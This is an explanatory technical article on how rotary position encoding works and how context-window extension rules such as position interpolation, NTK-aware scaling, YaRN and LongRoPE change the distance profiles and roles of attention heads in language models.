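# How context-window extension changes what attention heads do

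## Attention heads, rotary position encoding and the context window

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. The first LLaMA models, which Meta released in 2023, had a window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of English. Windows have since grown much longer. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) lists a window of about 262,000 tokens for Qwen3.6, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training on long inputs from the start takes a lot of compute, so developers usually train a model on short inputs and lengthen its window afterwards, which is called context-window extension. Extension changes how the model represents the positions of tokens, so it most directly affects attention heads, which move information from one token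 to another.

Researchers have worked out what some individual attention heads do. One head may attend to the previous token regardless of the text's content, while another finds a fact earlier in the document and copies it into the answer. Much of this knowledge comes from studying short inputs, often in models without extended context windows.

### What an attention head computes

Nearly all language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* in 2017. A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them. Every layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, each with 64 dimensions, and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has 32, each with 128.

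Take the token at position $m$, with vector $x_m$. The head multiplies $x_m$ by three matrices of learned weights to produce a query $q_m = W_Q x_m$, a key $k_m = W_K x_m$ and a value $v_m = W_V x_m$. It then compares the query at $m$ with the key of every token at or before $m$. Each comparison yields a number, the logit:

$$s_{m,n} = \frac{q_m^\top k_n}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $n$ is the position of the token under comparison and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the head. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ stops the logits from growing just because the head has more dimensions. The softmax function turns the logits into attention weights:

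$$\alpha_{m,n} = \frac{e^{s_{m,n}}}{\sum_{\ell \le m} e^{s_{m,\ell}}}$$

The weights are positive and sum to one, so a token can gain attention only if others lose it. Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, a token whose logit is a few units above the rest gets nearly all of the attention. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds the product, $W_O \sum_n \alpha_{m,n} v_n$, to the vector of the token at $m$.

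*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) splits this computation into two separable parts. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. In most current open models, the position encoding acts on queries and keys but not values. If a developer changes the encoding and keeps all the weights fixed, the immediate effect is therefore on where each head reads. Effects on content follow indirectly, since heads in later layers receive vectors that earlier heads have already altered. Further training can change both parts.

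### How RoPE encodes distance

The formulas above reflect token order only in the rule that a head cannot read from later tokens. Without that rule, as Li notes, shuffling the input would shuffle the output in the same way. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a position-dependent pattern of sines and cosines to each token's vector, chosen partly because it might let a model handle sequences longer than those in its training. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed rotary position encoding (RoPE), which instead rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions.

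RoPE divides the dimensions of a head into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. For one pair that rotates at a speed of $\theta$ radians per token, let $R(\phi)$ denote rotation by the angle $\phi$. The query at position $m$ becomes $R(m\theta)q$ and the key at position $n$ becomes $R(n\theta)k$. Transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation, so the dot product is

$$\big(R(m\theta)q\big)^\top R(n\theta)k = q^\top R(-m\theta)\,R(n\theta)\,k = q^\top R\big((n-m)\theta\big)k$$

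The absolute positions have dropped out and only their difference remains. Writing $\delta$ for the angle by which the query is ahead of the key before any rotation, the same quantity is $|q||k|\cos(\delta + (m-n)\theta)$. The full logit adds up these terms over all pairs $r$:

$$s_{m,n} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{r=0}^{d/2-1} |q^{(r)}||k^{(r)}| \cos\big(\delta_r + (m-n)\theta_r\big)$$

The content of the two tokens and the head's weights determine the lengths and the starting angles $\delta_r$. The distance between the tokens affects the logit only through the product $(m-n)\theta_r$. A head can give a pair of dimensions a large effect on the logit by making the query and key long in those dimensions, or almost no effect by making them short.

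The speeds follow the rule $\theta_r = b^{-2r/d}$, where $b$ is the RoPE base, originally 10,000. A head with 128 dimensions has 64 frequency pairs, whose speeds run from one radian per token down to roughly one ten-thousandth of a radian. Some of these pairs work out as follows:

| Pair $r$ | Speed (radians per token) | Tokens per full turn | Turns in 4,096 tokens | Turns in 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
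| 0 | 1 | 6.3 | 652 | 20,372 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 63 | 65 | 2,037 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 628 | 6.5 | 204 |
| 45 | 0.00154 | 4,080 | 1.004 | 31 |
| 46 | 0.00133 | 4,712 | 0.87 | 27 |
| 63 | 0.000115 | 54,410 | 0.08 | 2.4 |

Dimension pairs that rotate quickly distinguish sharply between neighbouring tokens, but their angles repeat every few tokens. Pairs that rotate slowly change little from one position to the next, so a match between query and key in those dimensions persists over long distances.

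Su and colleagues listed as a property of RoPE that the dependence between tokens decays with distance, and later work often gave this as the reason RoPE is useful. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*. They proved that for any query and any chosen distance, there is a key whose attention weight peaks at that distance. In the formula above, this happens when the starting angles cancel the rotation at that distance. They also showed that with random queries and keys, the expected logit is zero at every distance. The decay appears when the query and key start out aligned, which they often don't in trained heads. The effect of a change to RoPE on a head therefore depends on which pairs of dimensions the head uses.

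RoPE is common in open models but not universal, and its settings vary. According to Li's survey, Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000, GLM-5 rotates 64 dimensions of a head and leaves 192 unrotated, and Kimi K3 does not use RoPE. Several leading developers do not publish their models' position encoding.

### Why a model fails beyond its trained length

The RoPE formula is defined for any distance between tokens, so a developer can feed 4,096 tokens to a model trained on 2,048. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports what happens to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On a collection of books, LLaMA 7B's perplexity was 7.20 at 2,048 tokens and above 1,000 at 4,096, which is comparable to that of an untrained model.

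Beyond its context window, a model can fail to use nearby text as well as distant text. Chen and colleagues report that a model with a 2,048-token window cannot answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence is at position 2,900, only 100 tokens away. This happens because of the softmax. If tokens at unfamiliar distances receive very large logits, they take attention away from every other token, including those close by. To show how large the values can become, Chen and colleagues fitted the RoPE formula for a 128-dimension head to random values at distances below 2,048. The fitted curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 inside that range and went beyond 8,000 outside it.

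Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, traced poor extrapolation to the dimension pairs that rotate slowly. Llama 2 trained on 4,096 tokens. As the table shows, pairs 0 to 45 complete at least one full turn within that length, so training covers every angle they can take. The remaining 18 pairs, which make up the last 36 of the head's 128 dimensions, do not complete a turn, and the slowest covers only about 27 degrees. Past 4,096 tokens these pairs reach angles that never occurred in training. Over such a short arc a cosine looks like a gentle slope, and training can settle on large contributions to the attention score that offset one another within the arc but need not do so at larger angles.

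Two findings support this explanation. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with larger bases, the contribution of the first 92 dimensions to attention scores stayed fairly steady over long distances, while that of the last 36 varied widely. They also lowered the base, which makes every pair turn faster, and kept the training length at 4,096 tokens. Performance on longer inputs improved, and the improvement sped up near bases of 2,608, 1,304 and 652, at which the slowest pairs cover a quarter, a half and the whole of a turn. At a base of 500, performance declined only gradually, even past 48,000 tokens. This second finding is better evidence than the pattern in attention scores because the researchers changed the coverage of angles and the failure on longer inputs changed with it.

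The boundary between safe and unsafe pairs is less exact than the formula suggests. Li cautions that Liu and colleagues verified their law mainly on Llama 2, and cites later work in which slow pairs received less effective training than their periods imply, because ordinary text contains few real long-range dependencies. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, points out that the pairs that fail beyond the trained length are the ones that change steadily over a long input, and which could in principle distinguish long distances from longer ones. The pairs that carry over safely are periodic, so their values repeat at many different distances.

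Extension usually involves two steps. The developer first changes RoPE, for example by dividing all positions so that they fit inside the trained range (position interpolation), and then trains the model further on long documents. Chen and colleagues tested each step alone and both together on LLaMA 7B. More than 10,000 training steps on long text with RoPE unchanged extended the effective window only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens. On the same books as before, that model's perplexity was 7.21 at 2,048 tokens and 7.69 at 8,192, so the additional text did not help it predict. Position interpolation with no further training reduced perplexity at 8,192 tokens from over 1,000 to under 20, still far worse than the original model on short input. Interpolation followed by 1,000 training steps reduced it to 6.95. Comparing heads before and after extension therefore usually mixes the effects of the changed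 encoding with those of the changed weights.

### Head roles and how researchers detect them

A head role is the function a head performs in some test. The test may measure only the head's attention weights, or also how its output affects the model's prediction.

The simplest heads are position heads, which attend to a fixed relative position whatever the tokens are. The usual example is the previous-token head, which Barbero and colleagues define as a head whose weight on the preceding token, $\alpha_{m,m-1}$, exceeds $1-\epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$ at every position up to a maximum length $N$. In practice, researchers plot the attention weights as a grid and look for a stripe just below the diagonal. In the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found this pattern in head 8 and a related one, in which each token attends to itself, in head 5. Because the definition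 includes $N$, a head that meets it at 2,000 tokens may not meet it at 128,000.

Induction heads continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If the sequence contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, detect them by showing the model a sequence of random tokens and then the same sequence again. Random tokens rule out the possibility that the head is relying on common phrases. The head must meet two conditions:

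- Prefix matching: it attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. The prefix-matching score measures how much of its attention goes there.
- Copying: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to, meaning here the score that the model gives that token as a candidate for the next word.

Real heads meet these conditions to varying degrees, though Olsson and colleagues found a clear group far above chance. An induction head finds B using information about which token came before B, and a previous-token head in an earlier layer has to supply that information. Damage to the previous-token head would therefore also impair the induction head.

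Retrieval heads copy needed information from anywhere in a long input. The test that Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) devised in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* plants an unrelated sentence in a long text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. While the model writes its answer, the researchers check each head at each token. The head scores a hit when the token the model is writing belongs to the planted sentence and the head's most attended input token is that same token, inside the planted sentence. With $g_h$ for the set of tokens on which head $h$ scores a hit and $N_s$ for the tokens of the planted sentence,

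$$\text{retrieval score of } h = \frac{|g_h \cap N_s|}{|N_s|}$$

A head that scores hits on nine tokens of a ten-token sentence gets 0.9. Wu and colleagues planted each of three sentences at ten depths in texts of 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, which gave about 600 trials per model. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average score across these trials reached 0.1. This threshold is low, and the score depends only on which token gets the most attention. A head whose attention becomes more diffuse in longer inputs can therefore keep its score while passing on much less of the right token's content, as long as that token still gets the most attention.

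An attention sink is an early token, usually the first, that receives a great deal of attention but contributes little content. Many kinds of head can produce one. Because attention weights must sum to one, a head that finds no match must still attend to something. Barbero and colleagues describe a Gemma 7B head that attends to an apostrophe when the previous token is one, and to the start-of-text marker otherwise. Wu and colleagues saw retrieval heads attend mainly to the first token when the model made up an answer instead of finding the planted sentence. The measurement is the share of a head's attention that falls on the first token, and a high share on one input does not rule out a more specific function on another.

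### Correlational and causal evidence

Attention weights show where a head reads from, but not whether the model uses what the head copies. A retrieval head that attends to the right token would get the same retrieval score even if other heads supplied the answer, so researchers have to intervene to find out whether the model uses that head's output.

In ablation, the researcher switches off a head, or some of its dimensions, and observes what the model can no longer do. Wu and colleagues masked the highest-scoring retrieval heads and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. With 50 retrieval heads masked, around 5 per cent of the total, every model they tested fell below 50 on the planted-sentence test, while masking random heads did much less damage. The comparison is needed because removing enough heads of any kind will harm a model. In activation patching, the researcher runs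 the model on two inputs that call for different answers, copies a head's output from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. Patching keeps the head's output within the range later layers normally receive, which ablation may not do.

Causal evidence is scarcer for large models than for small ones. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations and found that induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning (the improvement in prediction as the context grows) in small models that have only attention layers. They did not ablate their largest models, and they describe the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning there as correlational. They measured in-context learning by comparing predictions of the 50th token with predictions of the 500th, which is near the end of the 512-token context. Ablations are also harder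 to interpret in full transformers, which have feed-forward layers between the attention layers. Removing a head can disrupt a later layer even if the head had no meaningful role, and a mechanism that uses two heads may keep working when it loses one.

The single head may also be the wrong unit of analysis. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines transformers trained on artificial sequences for which the correct computation is known and has independent parts. The model need not give each part its own head, because the task constrains only the heads' combined contribution. If training on long documents redistributes such a computation, individual heads could change while the overall function stays the same. Newer methods analyze units smaller than heads. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention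 patterns through interactions between features, which are units of meaning in a model's vectors. However, most evidence on models with extended context windows still concerns whole heads.

Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse-engineering models would help explain their safety problems and perhaps anticipate new ones. Olsson and colleagues warned that a model's behaviour is harder to anticipate after a long context. Anyone who monitors a model through its internals therefore needs to know whether the roles assigned to its attention heads still apply on long inputs. If a researcher identifies a head's role on inputs of 2,000 tokens and a developer then extends the context window to 128,000, the head may no longer perform that role at the new length, or even at the old one.

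## What each rotary scaling rule does to a head with fixed weights

Suppose a developer rescales RoPE and does not train the model any further. Every weight matrix stays the same, so two given tokens still produce the same query and key before rotation. Only the speeds of the frequency pairs differ. Let $\theta'_r$ be the new speed of pair $r$ and $c_r = \theta'_r/\theta_r$ the fraction of its original speed that it keeps. For two tokens $D$ positions apart, the logit becomes

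$$\ell'(D) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{r=0}^{d/2-1} |q^{(r)}||k^{(r)}| \cos\big(\delta_r + c_r D\,\theta_r\big)$$

The original logit $\ell(D)$ is the same sum with every $c_r$ equal to 1. The head's distance profile is the logit as a function of $D$ for fixed token content. A scaling rule mainly sets the values of $c_r$.

This calculation is exact for heads in the first layer, where a RoPE model's token vectors contain no position information. In later layers the queries and keys also change, so the formula describes only the direct effect of the scaling rule.

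The worked example below uses a head with 128 dimensions, a base of 10,000 and a window of 4,096 tokens, as in Llama 2. Extending the window to 32,768 tokens gives a scaling factor $s$ of 8.

### Position interpolation

At about the time that Chen and colleagues published position interpolation (PI), a developer known as kaiokendev described the same idea in a blog post, extending a window from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. The rule replaces each position $m$ with $m/s$, so every pair keeps the same fraction of its speed, $c_r = 1/s$. Substituting this into the logit gives

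$$\ell_{\text{PI}}(D) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{r} |q^{(r)}||k^{(r)}| \cos\Big(\delta_r + \frac{D}{s}\,\theta_r\Big) = \ell\Big(\frac{D}{s}\Big)$$

With the query and key fixed, the new logit at distance $D$ equals the old logit at distance $D/s$, so the distance profile is stretched by a factor of $s$. Its peaks keep their heights and order, but with $s = 8$, a peak at 20 tokens moves to 160. A head that attends to the preceding token would now attend most to the token eight places back.

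PI keeps every angle inside the range that training covered. At 32,768 tokens, each pair has turned as far as it used to at 4,096, and the pairs' angles still combine in ways that the original rotation passes through. However, PI reduces local resolution. Pair 0 used to turn 57 degrees from one token to the next and now turns 7. Because the speeds form a geometric sequence, dividing them all by 8 has the same effect as moving each pair about 14 places towards the slow end, so pair 0, the fastest, now turns about as fast as pair 14 did before.

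The stretched profile also uses fractional distances, which never occurred in training. The new logit for adjacent tokens, for example, is the old logit at a distance of one eighth of a token. Chen and colleagues argued that this does little harm because the cosines are smooth. They bounded how far the profile can deviate from a straight line between two whole-number distances, and found this bound about 600 times smaller than the corresponding bound for distances longer than any in training. But a ratio of two upper bounds does not show how actual logits behave. In *YaRN*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) consider the bound insufficient to predict what happens inside the model.

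They also report that models extended with PI began to degrade beyond a scaling factor of about 8, even after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues' own results were better when they extended LLaMA 7B by a factor of 16. After fine-tuning, its perplexity on books was 6.77 at 32,768 tokens, compared with 7.04 at 4,096. But perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can miss damage to the few predictions that depend on exact local order.

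### NTK-aware scaling

bloc97 proposed NTK-aware scaling in a 2023 Reddit post, and Peng and colleagues later wrote it up. The name refers to the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how neural networks learn. According to this theory, networks have trouble learning fine detail when their input encoding lacks high frequencies. Since PI removes the highest frequencies, bloc97 suggested leaving the fastest pair alone and slowing the others progressively more.

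A larger RoPE base has this effect. Pair 0 turns at one radian per token whatever the base, and the new base $b'$ is chosen so that the slowest pair, $r = d/2 - 1$, slows by exactly $s$:

$$b'^{\frac{d-2}{d}} = s\, b^{\frac{d-2}{d}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad b' = b\, s^{\frac{d}{d-2}}, \qquad c_r = s^{-\frac{2r}{d-2}}$$

In the example, $b' = 10{,}000 \times 8^{128/126}$, or about 82,700. Pair 32 keeps 0.35 of its speed and pair 63 keeps one eighth.

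This rule changes the shape of a head's profile if the head combines several pairs. The old profile would be stretched by a single factor $a$ only if every pair rotated at $1/a$ of its original speed, but pair 0 requires $a = 1$ and pair 63 requires $a = 8$. A head that relies on a single pair $r$ still has its profile stretched, by $1/c_r$. When a head combines pairs, each pair may be at an angle that occurred in training while the combination of angles never did.

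Some angles also fall outside the range seen in training. Pair 46, the fastest pair that did not complete a turn in training, keeps 0.219 of its speed, so it reaches the end of its trained arc at $4{,}096/0.219$, or about 18,700 tokens. Pairs 47 to 62 pass the end of theirs between 18,700 and 31,700 tokens, and only pair 63 stays within its arc over the full 32,768. Judged by the angles alone, a nominal factor of 8 therefore extends the context safely by a factor of about 4.6.

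Published results agree with this. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *LongRoPE2* that the formula slows the pairs too little, so perplexity rises before the input reaches the target length. Peng and colleagues found that $s$ has to be set higher than the intended extension. They also report that NTK-aware scaling does much better than PI without fine-tuning, but that it does worse with fine-tuning, which they attribute to the out-of-range angles.

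Liu and colleagues' work on extrapolation provides a stricter choice of base. It requires every pair that did not complete a turn in training to slow by at least $s$:

$$b' \ge b^{\,\ln(L'/2\pi)/\ln(L/2\pi)}$$

Here $L$ and $L'$ are the old and new window lengths. In the example, the base becomes about 192,000. Pair 46 then stays within its arc, but pair 63 slows by a factor of 18 and pair 16 keeps 0.48 of its speed instead of 0.59. Shang and colleagues call this formula the most widely adopted NTK-based method and use "NTK" to mean it, so results reported for "NTK scaling" may refer to either formula.

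### Raising the base without a formula

Other developers simply picked a large base. *Code Llama* (2023), on Meta's programming models, reports a base of 1,000,000 and fine-tuning on sequences of 16,384 tokens. The NTK-aware formula would give only about 41,000 for that length. Code Llama's developers said they wanted to make attention over long distances easier, whereas PI is meant to keep rotations within their trained range. At a base of 1,000,000, pair 32 takes 6,283 tokens to complete a turn instead of 628, so a query and key that match in those dimensions stay aligned over about ten times the distance.

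In the same year, *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023) called this approach "adjusted base frequency". In its experiments, models had to return the first sentence of the input. With RoPE unchanged, Llama 2 could not attend effectively beyond 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, even after extensive training on long text. Raising the base worked better than the other variants tested, including PI. The exact value mattered little, because the base affects the encoding only logarithmically. Doubling $s$ under PI halves every speed, while doubling the base leaves pair 0 unchanged and slows pair 32 by 29 per cent.

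Later experiments gave different answers on whether to use a larger base than the NTK-aware formula gives. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) started from Llama 3, whose base is 500,000. For a 64,000-token window the formula gave about 4 million, but 8 million worked better. For 512,000 tokens it gave 64 million, but 128 million and 256 million both worked better. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) tested bases of 2, 4 and 8 million when extending a model for images and text from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, and found the formula's 4 million sufficient. The two results do not directly conflict, because the second paper's models use a variant of RoPE adapted to images and its extension factor was 4, compared with 8 for the 64,000-token Llama 3 model. All of these comparisons were made after further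 training, which can compensate for a poor choice of base.

### YaRN

Peng and colleagues dropped the single base and set each pair's speed according to how many turns it makes within the original window:

$$\rho_r = \frac{L\,\theta_r}{2\pi}$$

A pair that makes many turns tells the head only about relative distance, and the head needs it to separate neighbouring tokens. A pair that never completes a turn is different, because its angle to the first token is unique at every position. Peng and colleagues presume that the model can use such pairs to work out absolute position. YaRN therefore leaves the fast pairs alone, divides the slow ones by $s$ as PI does, and blends the two treatments in between:

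$$c_r = \gamma_r + \frac{1-\gamma_r}{s}, \qquad \gamma_r = \begin{cases} 0 & \rho_r < \alpha \\ \dfrac{\rho_r - \alpha}{\beta - \alpha} & \alpha \le \rho_r \le \beta \\ 1 & \rho_r > \beta \end{cases}$$

For LLaMA models, the YaRN paper recommends $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 32$, which were found by experiment, and it advises tuning them for other models. In the example, pair 20 makes 36.7 turns in 4,096 tokens and pair 21 makes 31.7, so only pairs 0 to 20 exceed the upper limit of 32 turns and keep their speeds. The lower limit of one turn falls between pairs 45 and 46, so the blend covers pairs 21 to 45, and pairs 46 to 63 slow by a factor of 8. Pairs that did not complete a full turn in training therefore stay within the range of angles seen in training, which corrects the main fault of the NTK-aware formula.

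YaRN also divides every logit by a temperature $t$ before the softmax:

$$\alpha_{m,n} = \text{softmax}_n\Big(\frac{q_m^\top k_n}{t\sqrt{d}}\Big), \qquad \sqrt{1/t} = 0.1 \ln s + 1$$

For $s = 8$ the square root is 1.208, so all logits grow by a factor of $1.208^2$, or 1.46. If one token's logit is 2 above another's, the ratio of their attention weights rises from 7.4 to about 18.5. The multiplier is the same for every head, pair and distance, so it sharpens attention without changing which token gets the most weight. In practice, the software multiplies each query and key by 1.208 as part of the rotation, which requires no change to the attention code. Peng and colleagues fitted the formula to the temperatures that gave the lowest perplexity at various values of $s$, in LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. The formula also worked fairly well for Llama 2, so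 the evidence comes from one family of models.

*Resonance RoPE* (Wang, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2024) applies the blend to the length of a turn instead of the speed. Pair 32 then keeps about 0.15 of its speed, compared with 0.28 under Peng and colleagues' formula. Peng and colleagues mention that blending the turn lengths would also work, but a twofold difference in the middle pairs matters when predicting what happens to a particular head, and you can't tell from the name "YaRN" which version a model uses.

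Wang and colleagues also point out that long inputs rotate even an unchanged fast pair to slightly new angles. Pair 0 completes a turn every 6.28 tokens, so no two whole-number positions give exactly the same angle. Their method rounds the length of each turn to a whole number, here 6, so that the fast pairs only repeat angles from training beyond the window. They report that adding this to YaRN improved results on long text. The new angles were already very close to ones from training, so this correction is much smaller than the one YaRN makes to the slow pairs.

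### The same head under each rule

The table gives the fraction of its original speed that each pair keeps in the worked example. The last column uses Code Llama's base.

| Pair | Turns in 4,096 tokens | PI | NTK-aware (base 82,700) | YaRN | Base 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 652 | 0.125 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 65 | 0.125 | 0.590 | 1 | 0.316 |
| 20 | 36.7 | 0.125 | 0.517 | 1 | 0.237 |
| 21 | 31.7 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.993 | 0.221 |
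| 26 | 15.5 | 0.125 | 0.424 | 0.533 | 0.154 |
| 32 | 6.5 | 0.125 | 0.348 | 0.281 | 0.100 |
| 45 | 1.004 | 0.125 | 0.226 | 0.125 | 0.039 |
| 46 | 0.87 | 0.125 | 0.219 | 0.125 | 0.037 |
| 63 | 0.08 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.011 |
| *All logits multiplied by* | | 1 | 1 | 1.46 | 1 |

YaRN slows pairs 1 to 28 less than NTK-aware scaling does, and pairs 29 to 62 more. Under YaRN, a head that uses only pairs 0 to 20 keeps its distance profile, apart from the sharpening. A head that uses only pairs 46 to 63 has its profile stretched eightfold, as under PI. The effect on heads that combine fast and slow pairs is harder to predict.

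To see why, suppose an artificial head uses only pairs 16 and 32, with equal strength, and its starting angles make both cosines peak at a distance of 20 tokens. Pair 16 repeats every 63 tokens, so its cosine is nearly the same at distances of 20 and 83. Pair 32 turns ten times more slowly, so its cosine is lower at 83, and the sum is highest at 20. The next table shows the two highest peaks in the sum of the cosines, before applying YaRN's temperature.

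| Rule | Highest peak (tokens) | Sum of cosines | Next peak (tokens) | Sum of cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original RoPE | 20 | 2.000 | 83 | 1.809 |
| PI | 160 | 2.000 | 663 | 1.809 |
| NTK-aware | 34 | 1.997 | 140 | 1.959 |
| YaRN | 83 | 1.999 | 20 | 1.990 |
| Base 1,000,000 | 262 | 1.998 | 63 | 1.991 |

PI moves both peaks and preserves the gap in height between them. NTK-aware scaling moves the preferred distance less, but shrinks the gap from 0.19 to 0.04. Under YaRN, the faster pair, 16, still peaks at 20 tokens, but pair 32 now peaks at 71. This slightly favours the repeat of pair 16's peak at 83, so the head's preferred distance jumps. Real heads can use many more pairs, which makes such near-ties less likely. But the example shows that leaving the fast pairs unchanged does not guarantee that a head keeps its positional behaviour.

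### LongRoPE and searched factors

PI, NTK-aware scaling and YaRN derive the speeds from a formula, whereas *LongRoPE* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) searches for them. Each pair has its own factor $\lambda_r = 1/c_r$, which can take values from 1 to $1.25s$ in steps of 0.01. An evolutionary search starts with the factors that PI, NTK-aware scaling and YaRN would give, changes them at random, and keeps the sets with the lowest perplexity on a few long documents. Because even a fourfold extension allows about $4 \times 10^{167}$ combinations, the search is limited to sets in which $\lambda_r$ never decreases from one pair to the next slower one.

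Without any fine-tuning, the searched factors gave Llama 2 7B a perplexity of 11.34 on books at 16,384 tokens. PI gave 20.49, a length-dependent version of NTK-aware scaling gave 23.29, and YaRN gave 87.89. But on mathematical papers YaRN was second best, at 3.25 compared with 3.13 for the searched factors. Peng and colleagues report that YaRN consistently beat PI and NTK-aware scaling, and they support this with a perplexity comparison on mathematical papers. So the ranking of the formulas depends on the text, although Ding and colleagues' comparison on books used only five samples.

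The search also sets $\hat n$, the number of tokens at the start of the input that keep their original positions. Ding and colleagues reasoned that because these tokens receive a lot of attention, their encoding should change less. Under PI at 16,384 tokens, exempting the first 16 tokens reduced perplexity slightly, from 20.49 to 19.64, but exempting the first 256 raised it to 34.65.

With the exemption, when a query at position $m$, after the exempt tokens, reads an exempt token at position $n$, the angle between them is $m\theta_r/\lambda_r - n\theta_r$, which no longer depends only on the distance $m - n$. The positions also fall out of order. If PI with $s = 8$ exempts 16 tokens, the token at position 15 stays at 15 and the next one moves to 2. A head's logits for the first few tokens, where attention sinks usually form, then follow a different rule from its other logits.

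Comparisons that include searched factors also suggest that a rule must do more than keep slow pairs within their trained arcs. Shang and colleagues extended Phi3-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 2,048 to 128,000 tokens, a factor of 64. YaRN, LongRoPE and the stricter NTK formula all slowed the pairs that don't complete a full turn within the original window by at least 64, yet their results differed. YaRN, which slowed these pairs by exactly 64, did worst, but larger factors were not always better, since LongRoPE used smaller factors than the NTK formula and still beat it.

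They attribute this to slow pairs being undertrained on ordinary text. Their search measured perplexity only on a planted sentence that the model had to retrieve from the start of a long text. It put the boundary between preserved and slowed pairs earlier than theory predicts, at pair 25 instead of 31 in Phi3-mini and at pair 30 instead of 35 in Llama 3 8B. The best factors were slightly above $s$. This fits their explanation, although larger factors might help for other reasons.

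Even the assumption that slower pairs need more scaling may be too strict. *DCIS* (2024) removed that constraint from LongRoPE's search and fine-tuned on 16,000 tokens. Perplexity and passkey retrieval both improved at 64,000 tokens, with scaling factors that rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern. If a model works well with such irregular factors, a simple rule about fast and slow pairs won't predict how its heads' profiles change.

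Training reduces these differences considerably. When Ding and colleagues extended Llama 2 7B to 64,000 tokens, perplexity on mathematical papers without fine-tuning was 72.54 with PI, 4.15 with YaRN and 3.22 with scaling factors found by search. After fine-tuning, these fell to 2.44, 2.42 and 2.36. Because the models started with very different perplexities and ended with similar ones, their weights presumably had to change by different amounts.

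### Fixed and length-dependent scaling

A developer can apply any of these rules in two ways. With fixed scaling, $s$ is a constant, and a prompt of 50 tokens passes through the same rescaled RoPE as one of 30,000. Every head's distance profile then changes on short inputs too, which is one reason extended models can lose some performance on short text. With dynamic scaling, $s$ depends on the current input length $l$:

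$$s(l) = \max\big(1,\ l/L\big)$$

In the example, a 4,000-token input leaves RoPE unchanged, an 8,192-token input gives $s = 2$, and $s$ reaches 8 only at 32,768 tokens. Peng and colleagues call the combination of this method with NTK-aware scaling Dynamic NTK, and report that it works exceptionally well on models without fine-tuning. Performance then declines gradually past the original window instead of collapsing at a set length.

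Under dynamic scaling, a head has no single distance profile. Two tokens 100 positions apart get different logits early and late in a long conversation, because each new token beyond the original window changes $s$ and every rotation with it. To save work, software usually stores the keys of earlier tokens after rotating them, but those stored keys are wrong once $s$ changes. Peng and colleagues advise storing keys before rotation. Li mentions fixing $s$ for the whole session as another option.

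LongRoPE falls between the two approaches. Ding and colleagues search for a separate set of factors, with less interpolation, for inputs below 8,000 tokens. Shang and colleagues train the model with both encodings and use the original RoPE whenever the input fits the original window, so any change in a head on these short inputs comes from the new weights, not the encoding.

### Which rules recent models use

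Qwen 7B used Dynamic NTK in 2023, but recent open models mostly use a large base, with or without YaRN. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of training practice, describes developers pairing PI, NTK-aware scaling, YaRN or a raised base with training that gradually introduces longer documents. The following settings come from Li's survey, which draws on technical reports and published configurations up to August 2026.

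| Model | Position encoding | Which inputs it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Base 1,000,000 for a window of 32,000 tokens; YaRN for up to 131,000 | Base: all inputs. YaRN: only when a user extends the window |
| Qwen3.6 | Base 10,000,000 for 262,000 tokens; YaRN for up to about 1 million | As for Qwen3, but only in layers with full attention |
| LongCat-Flash | Base 10,000,000 for 131,000 tokens | All inputs |
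| GLM-5 | Base 1,000,000 | All inputs |
| Phi-3.5 | LongRoPE, with training on mixed lengths | Factors differ for short and long inputs in the published method |
| Kimi K3 | No RoPE | None |

Fixed YaRN scaling applies to short prompts as well as long ones, so the same Qwen3 weights can have two sets of distance profiles, depending on whether YaRN is switched on. Models can also acquire a large rotary base at different stages of training. Qwen2's developers raised the base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 late in pretraining, when they lengthened the window from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, which leaves an earlier model to compare with. If a developer uses a large base from the start, the heads don't undergo a change of encoding.

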